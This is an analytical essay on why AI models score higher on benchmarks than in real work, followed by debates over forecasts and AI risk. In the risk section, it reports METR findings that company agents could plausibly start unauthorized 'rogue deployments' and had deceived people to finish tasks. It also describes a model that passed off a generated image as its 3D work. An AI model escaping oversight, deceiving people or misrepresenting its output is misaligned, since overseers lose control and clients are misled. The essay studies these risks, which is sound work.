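A correct proof gives a mathematician most of what they want, but a program can pass its tests and still be useless to the people who asked for it. In March 2026 METR measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark in which OpenAI had found faulty tests and leaked answers.

### Code that passes its tests but gets refused

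Each software project in the benchmark has maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes written by five AI models. It also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, though they may have guessed from the style or recognized an old change.

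The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes again. Reviewers disagree about what good code looks like, so even a perfect model would probably have some changes rejected. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were merged as often as the human ones would score 100%.

For example, suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 56 of 100 tasks, and the maintainers would merge 22 of them. Dividing 22% by 68% gives an adjusted merge rate of about 32%. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests. The gap is 56 − 32 = 24 points, the same as the average gap METR found. The maintainers would refuse 34 of the 56 passing changes, or about 24 after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that pass.

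The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good changes from models as often as they reject good changes from people. If maintainers approved some of the old human changes because they recognized them, the 68% is too high and the models did somewhat better than METR's figures suggest.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. Still others worked but were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Newer Claude models more often failed only on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

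Bad style is a less serious fault than an unfixed bug, but maintainers' fussiness about style explains little of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores.

METR does not claim that models are incapable of writing mergeable code, because better prompting might prevent many of the rejections. The models also had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, but they also ignored missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do better.

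Developers now try to get their models to write mergeable code. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, another programming benchmark, it told the model to follow each project's conventions, avoid unrelated cleanup and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no score for Astra without these instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much the instructions helped.

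### Do programmers work faster with AI?

Even a change that maintainers would merge saves no time if instructing the model and correcting its work takes longer than writing the code by hand. METR tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

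This was a strong result about early-2025 tools in the hands of people who knew their projects well. It is now history, because the tools have changed a great deal. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the data gave an unreliable answer:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
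|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero. A bigger problem is that more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One said that going back to the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

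A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. AI then saves 18.5% of the time overall, but a trial without those 30 tasks will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR says that its difficulties seem to affect a minority of programmers and tasks, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* presents them as a general refusal to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some programmers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only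 very weak evidence of how much faster.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the results and estimates that AI made the work 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where the programmers had expected a large benefit. The programmers' predictions were therefore somewhat accurate, and the tasks they held back would probably have raised the average. Both figures are well below the gains that many programmers report.

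### Faster at what?

Part of the disagreement is about what "faster" means. People who get a new tool also change what they work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three ways to measure the benefit:

1. how much less time the tasks people did before AI take with it,
2. how much less time the tasks they do now take than they would have taken without AI,
3. how much more valuable their work as a whole has become.

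METR gives the example of an engineer who used to spend an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI makes code changes twice as fast but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, so now writes four documents and eight code changes. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33% (8/6). Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours instead of eight, so the gain on the new tasks is 50% (12/8).

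The gain in value is between the two. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or by 41%. The three figures move apart quickly as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a code change used to take five hours and now takes one:

| Measure | Code twice as fast | Code five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value | 41% | 124% |
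| New tasks | 50% | 200% |

METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of weeks. Counting those weeks as time saved overstates the benefit, because the researcher would never have spent them and the project may hardly need a dashboard.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models mathematically how a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. METR notes that the order of the three measures depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task. That assumption is doubtful, because the programmers in the 2025 trial did not know whether AI helped them.

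A survey published the same month fits the theory rather well. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Even the lower figures may be too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

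### Freelance projects and office work

Programming is unusual because so much of it can be tested automatically. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

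When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (6 out of 240). Nearly half of the failures that Scale Labs analyzed involved amateurish work, and over a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

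With 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about five points either way, so luck can't explain the sixfold increase. Some of the increase comes from a better setup rather than better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticized its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. This is still a fair test of what a model can do, because a business could use the same setup.

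Models do far better on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4. It published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

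Either score alone could mislead a reader into thinking that AI is about to replace most office workers (GDPval) or that it can do almost nothing (the freelance projects). The two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate video or 3D design software, while GDPval consists mostly of documents, slides and spreadsheets. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both improve. They also point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

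Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a whole job. It gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one small research organization are a small sample, but Epoch AI knows exactly what it wants from them, which the makers of a general benchmark can't know about every user.

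### Graders that check too little

Four things could explain why models do worse in real work than on benchmarks. The best-supported explanation is that automatic graders check less than users need. In METR's study, automatic graders and maintainers judged the same code, so harder tasks or worse prompts can't explain the 24-point gap between their results.

The Center for AI Safety had the same problem when it tried to replace its human evaluators. It built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for four earlier models matched the human average of 3.3%. On two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the judge passed 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while people had passed 6.3% and 8.3% respectively.

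One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can make a mistake. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make a good-looking picture that was not based on the 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of work agents are still bad at.

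However, the AI results held up much better under a proper check than the LK-99 claim did. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, and some of the projects it passed were good enough for a client. Automatic scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they overstate how much of the work a model can finish.

Training may make the problem worse. Developers can cheaply train a model on anything a program can score, so models improve fastest at getting high scores from such programs. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a high school student just to do well on the SAT.

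### Messier tasks

Real work also involves missing information, other people and goals that change halfway through. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its test tasks and ordinary work. In the tests, a program must be able to score each task, which leaves less room for judgment, and the agent never deals with other agents. Someone at work may spend the first hour finding out what the boss wants, whereas a benchmark has to state this at the start for the scoring to be fair.

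This explanation is very plausible, but harder to test. A good experiment would give a model a tidy version and a messy version of the same job. Comparing GDPval with the freelance projects is a poor substitute because the freelance projects also require different software. METR's second trial doesn't help much either. The new programmers' projects included smaller and less mature ones, so if old, complicated code were the main obstacle, they should have gained more from AI than the returning programmers. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the confidence intervals are so wide that this may be chance.

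Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. Mollick adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. If that is right, models will improve at messy computer work, but tests that consist of sending an agent some files still won't measure a large part of many jobs.

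### Small errors over many steps

A model can also be good at every step of a job and bad at the whole job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. A benchmark of single steps would give this model 99%, and a customer with a 100-step job would find that it usually fails. The same arithmetic could explain how models earn 65% of Epoch AI's points without meeting its standard. If a piece of work has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about once in 74 attempts.

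Small improvements then have large effects. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%. So a model that seems hopeless at long jobs may be only slightly less accurate per step than a dependable one.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs mistakes, but agents do repair some. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it too finishes about 90% of the time. Fixing mistakes is probably one reason agents could finish such long programs in MirrorCode, where they could keep comparing their work with the original.

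The evidence that accumulating errors cause these failures depends on the type of work. Success falls as tasks get longer on METR's programming tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. The models can't transcribe a piece of music, which takes a skilled person little time, yet they finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours. Accumulating errors therefore probably explain many failures in long programming jobs, but they can't be the main reason models fail at most freelance projects.

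### Companies that change slowly

Even when AI does a task well, a company may not earn more from it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports that American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years.

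Skeptics can fairly call these numbers disappointing for a technology whose makers expect it to transform the economy. But both numbers depend on how widely and how well people use AI, as well as on what it can do. Gallup reports that 16% of American employees use AI daily. If each of them became 10% more productive and nobody else gained anything, total output per hour would rise by about 1.6%. Over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which is hard to detect because productivity growth changes for many other reasons and nobody knows what it would have been without AI.

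Profits are an even less direct measure. A company that saves money with AI may pass the savings on to customers because its competitors have AI too, or spend them on the AI itself. Its employees may finish early without telling anyone. Programmers may write code faster while review, testing and deciding what to build take as long as before. If coding takes 30% of the time needed to release a product, doubling its speed saves 15% of the total time, and even instant coding would save only 30%.

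Some companies have also encouraged AI use instead of results. The Next Web reports that Amazon dropped a leaderboard of employees' token use and that Uber used up its AI budget in four months. Both companies found that using more tokens did not mean more output.

Estimates that start from individual tasks can be far too optimistic for related reasons. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, would raise productivity by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. A standard economic formula then gives a gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or between 17% and 18%. METR objects that people bring Claude the parts of their work that it is good at. Claude might translate a simple paragraph five times as fast without speeding up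 everything a translator does by the same amount.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganizing around computers. So a useful technology can take years to affect the statistics. But since a useless one would not affect them either, slow adaptation is a weak defense of AI unless other evidence shows that AI works. Slow adaptation also can't explain why maintainers refuse code or evaluators reject a freelance project, since no company had to reorganize for either.

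### Is the gap closing?

Models are getting better at real work. The best result on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. In OpenAI's launch tables, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor. METR estimated that the returning programmers in its trials went from losing time to saving it, though for the reasons METR gave, this is weak evidence.

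It is much less clear whether performance in real work is catching up with test scores. In METR's maintainer study, merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was barely significant and mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge was accurate on average for the older models it had been adjusted to, but scored newer ones two to three times too high. Newer models' work may look good enough to pass an automatic judge before it is good enough to satisfy a client.

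METR also converted its results into 50% time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough, because few of the benchmark's tasks are that long or that short. If the horizon based on maintainers' decisions also grew at METR's doubling time of 131 days, the sixfold increase from 8 to 50 minutes would take a little under a year. METR's data are too noisy to show whether the two horizons grow at the same rate.

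When people apply a stricter standard to AI, they still find an ability, but a smaller one, often half or a third of what the automatic score implied. Newer models have more of it. This is what one would expect if the automatic score overstated a real effect. In cold fusion, by contrast, the expected neutrons were almost entirely missing, and most reviewers judged that years of work had not made the effects any larger.

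The 2025 trial is the exception, because the claimed effect vanished when it was measured. The programmers felt a benefit of about 20%, but the tools had actually cost them time, even though the maintainers' decisions confirm that the tools could write code. Companies that rely on their employees' impressions could be making the same mistake. The tools' popularity now makes it harder to find out, because the people who value them most are the least willing to work without them for a trial.

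## What is left of the skeptics' case if the capabilities are real?

A skeptic can accept most of what outside testers report about AI and still doubt that it will transform the economy within a few years, or that it endangers anyone. People with access to a model can check what it can do now. Forecasts are about systems that nobody has built yet, and most risk claims are about harm that has not happened. A confirmed test result is some evidence for all three kinds of claim, but it is much stronger evidence for claims about present ability.

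### How much a confirmed result proves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

For illustration, suppose outside testers would confirm a real ability 90% of the time and an artifact, such as a score produced by leaked answers, 5% of the time. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that the ability is real by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Someone who starts at 1:19, or 5%, ends at 18:19, or about 49%. A second confirmation by completely different means would raise the odds to 324:19, or about 94%.

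A second tester who is likely to repeat the first one's mistake adds much less evidence. If that tester would confirm an artifact half the time, the second confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and raises the probability to 63%. With LK-99, other laboratories could expect to see the drop in resistance whether or not the material was a superconductor, so seeing it should hardly have changed the odds.

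The same results give little support to forecasts of future progress. One forecaster might expect AI to surpass every human expert by 2030, and another might expect this around 2045. Both have watched the same trends, so both probably expected models to be about as good as they are now. If today's scores had an 80% chance under the 2030 forecast and a 70% chance under the 2045 forecast, they would multiply the odds of the 2030 forecast by only 1.14. Someone who thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of the 2030 forecast from 50% to 53%.

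Choosing between the forecasts requires evidence on which they disagree. Suppose the fast view gives a 55% chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027, and the slow view gives 5%. If it happens, the odds that the fast view is right rise elevenfold. If it doesn't, they fall by about half, so one missed date is fairly weak evidence against the fast view.

If the capabilities are real, skeptics can no longer reject warnings about AI risk on the grounds that the systems don't work. But many people who are not worried about AI also expected it to become very capable, so test scores can't settle their disagreement with people who are worried.

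### Technologies that worked but came late

The skeptics' strongest fallback is to give up the comparison with cold fusion and compare AI with real technologies that arrived late or did less than their promoters promised. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear reactors work, but their electricity never became that cheap, and they supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

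*The Promise of the Driverless Future* lists similar promises about driverless cars. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's project, predicted in 2011 that they would be commercially available within five years. Uber projected full deployment in major cities by 2020, and General Motors' Cruise division raised billions of dollars on the promise of a commercial taxi service by 2019. All three predictions were much too early, but the technology was real. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and criticizes the resistance to them.

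This reference class fits the evidence from real work much better than cold fusion does, because stricter tests of AI have usually found a smaller ability rather than none. But skeptics chose these examples, as they chose cold fusion, because they had disappointed. A fair reference class would also include solar power, which became cheap sooner than most official forecasters expected.

### AI as a normal technology

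Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most careful case that change will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, people's decisions to adopt them, and their spread through society. Each of these happens at its own pace, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. They expect transformative effects to take decades.

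The skeptics' main evidence is historical. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Also, although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why progress in games is a poor guide to progress in driving. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Developers also improve driverless cars by letting them drive and learning from the results, but each round has to be safe enough for public roads, and the process has taken more than two decades.

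Skeptics extend their doubts about benchmarks to forecasts. Forecasters need questions with unambiguous answers, so they tend to ask about narrow skills. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but a machine could pass those exams without being able to replace a physicist. This is a good objection to many published forecasts, though it doesn't show that their predicted dates are too early.

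People often mistake this position for skepticism about AI's abilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane, and that readers who adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution and says, "We're not AI skeptics." By November, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to be the bottleneck. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

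Their position has changed in one important way. The 2025 essay held that effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception is sensible, but it makes the forecast of slow effects depend on whether AI can automate AI research, which adoption figures from ordinary firms don't measure.

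### Forecasts have missed in both directions

Gary Marcus has collected missed AI forecasts for years. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within about five years. Marcus pointed out that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. But his essay's title also looked like a poor forecast when OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later.

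METR's first trend, with time horizons doubling every seven months, was probably also too low. Starting from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it predicted about two hours and 26 minutes by November. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was 5 hours and 20 minutes, though the error ranges are wide.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics.

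The forecasts that came true late, or haven't yet, are mostly about using AI in hospitals and on roads, while those that proved too cautious are mostly about solving well-defined problems. These are only a few examples, chosen by people to support an argument, but the pattern is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. It gives skeptics good reason to distrust exact dates, but little reason to assume that everything will come later than forecast.

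### Patel and Erdil on timing

Patel thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, Patel expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. The argument relies partly on evidence from inside the companies:

- METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, with most of the acceleration probably due to AI.
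- Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.
- The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer.

METR's finding is the best evidence of these because METR is not reporting on itself. OpenAI's figure measures only how much its researchers use AI, not how much they benefit from it.

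Skeptics can object that research involves more than proving theorems. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method works. Systems that try thousands of ideas and keep the best could therefore make fast progress without much insight.

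Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a fast outcome is much less likely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion published two weeks later, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

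They disagree mainly about whether better software is enough. Erdil doubts a scenario in which companies' computing power and data stay fixed, but AI systems find ways to use them more efficiently, which makes the next systems better still. Erdil describes this as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. That is a twentyfold acceleration, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is twofold, and only on well-scoped tasks. If the pace doubled again every year, it would reach twentyfold in a little over three years, but one measurement can't show that it will.

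A bottleneck could also prevent a twentyfold acceleration of research. If a part that took a share s of the original time gets no faster, research as a whole can never become more than 1/s times as fast. AI would therefore have to speed up work that took more than 95% of the original time. Patel would presumably reply that mass trial and error can replace some of the slow part, which would raise the limit.

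There is some evidence that such a part exists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's results as they would a conference submission. They clearly rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

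In both runs, the agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures occurred.

This is directly relevant to Patel's forecast, but two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the researchers, and the result fits their view of AI, though they published the reviews so that others could judge. Stronger models have since come out, and if they fail in the same ways, the case for a bottleneck will be much better.

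Even Erdil, the slower forecaster in this dispute, isn't skeptical about what AI can do, and expects that by next year it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel doesn't think current models can do whole office jobs. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats an argument of the past year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

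### How far has anyone measured the risk?

The most direct outside assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The report drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, among other evidence.

METR studied whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions than at software work that is easy to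 check.

These conclusions combine measurements with judgment. METR can measure whether an agent completes a task, but "plausibly" is its judgment of what the results mean. The reassuring part is also dated, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The findings also show a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it in society. But the agents METR studied were already in use inside the companies that built them, so slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would not delay this kind of risk.

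Several steps between these findings and a catastrophe are still inference:

1. **Agents seek lasting power.** Agents deceived people to get tasks done, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.
2. **They escape control.** METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could not withstand a serious effort to stop them. Whether later ones could is a forecast.
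3. **They gain the means to do enormous harm.** Running on a company's computers is very different from controlling money, infrastructure or weapons.
4. **People fail to recover.** This depends on how governments and companies respond, which no test of a model can measure.

Small differences of opinion about such steps produce very different overall probabilities. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 6% for all four, while someone who gives each 80% gets 41%. No existing measurement rules out either figure, or a much lower one.

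Experts' published estimates are therefore judgments too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May, which is a useful check on the reasoning, but the conclusion is still a judgment. A skeptic can reject Christiano's figure without disputing any test scores, but putting the risk near zero is also a judgment.

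Predicting harm from deliberate misuse requires fewer inferences, because a person supplies the motive. Kimi K3 once completed a simulated attack on a company network. Real networks may have better defenses, and an attack on one company is not a catastrophe. But here the ability testers measured is close to the harm people fear.

### Price's opposite lesson from cold fusion

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks people usually draw the wrong lesson from cold fusion. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he argues that the field fell into a "reputation trap" in which scientists who looked at the evidence with an open mind risked their reputations, so few looked. He worries that the same could happen to warnings about new technologies.

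The argument depends on how much harm each of two kinds of error would do. Investigating a claim that turns out to be false wastes some time and money. Ignoring one that turns out to be true may mean losing a source of clean energy or allowing a disaster. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for possible heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Courts, by contrast, would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

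Price's slogan is "High stakes/low bar", and he suggests that a 5% chance of being right is more than enough to deserve attention. The reasoning fits in one line. An inquiry is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the claim is true, q is the chance that the inquiry finds this out in time to help, L is the loss it would then prevent, and C is its cost. Google spent about $10 million on cold fusion. If a working process were worth $100 billion and the research had a 10% chance of finding it, the money was well spent as long as cold fusion had more than a 0.1% chance of being real.

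Price's own record shows how easily someone can go from investigating a claim to believing it. In 2015 he thought cold fusion was already on its way into the mainstream, and he bet at long odds that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019 three physicists judged that neither had. By 2022 Price was at least 80% confident in the Japanese company Clean Planet's claims that it had produced large amounts of heat. According to a press report he quotes, the company's boiler was expected to be on sale in 2023, but as of 2026 nobody had released even a working prototype.

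Price also mistakes the share of experts who believe a claim for the probability that it is true. He argues that cold fusion clears his 5% bar partly because one of the Department of Energy's eighteen reviewers in 2004, or more than 5%, found the evidence completely convincing. None of this refutes the argument for inquiry, which works even if cold fusion is very probably false.

### Would it admit any alarming claim?

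Such a low bar is dangerous because anyone could clear it by claiming large enough stakes. If a stranger says that a machine in his garage will destroy the world, L becomes enormous, and even a tiny p seems to justify an investigation. Price raised this problem in 2015, when he asked whether science could escape reputation traps "without opening the floodgates" and said he was not sure.

Three restrictions would keep out most such claims. One is to compare inquiries with each other, since money spent on the garage can't be spent on anything else. The stranger can name any L he likes, but he has given nobody a reason to think p is more than negligible, so other projects will have a far better ratio of expected benefit to cost.

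Another is to start with the cheapest informative test and pay for more only if the result is encouraging. Repeated failure should then lower p. Suppose a claim starts at 5%, and each search has an even chance of finding the effect if it is real. After five searches that find nothing, the odds have fallen from 1:19 to 1:608, or about 0.16%. At some point, depending on L, it makes sense to stop. This works only if proponents agree beforehand on what counts as a fair search, which cold fusion's supporters often failed to do.

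The third restriction is that a low bar does not justify every response to a warning. Price's argument assumes that little is lost if the alarm is false, which is true of a research grant or a round of tests but not always of other responses.

Claims about AI risk easily justify further inquiry. Testers have confirmed many of the abilities involved, and METR has found agents that could plausibly take the first step without permission. Further testing also costs little compared with what companies spend on building the systems. A long halt to AI development needs a stronger justification because it would delay whatever good the technology does. Its supporters need to show a much higher probability of serious harm than an inquiry requires, and give good reason to think the halt would prevent that harm.
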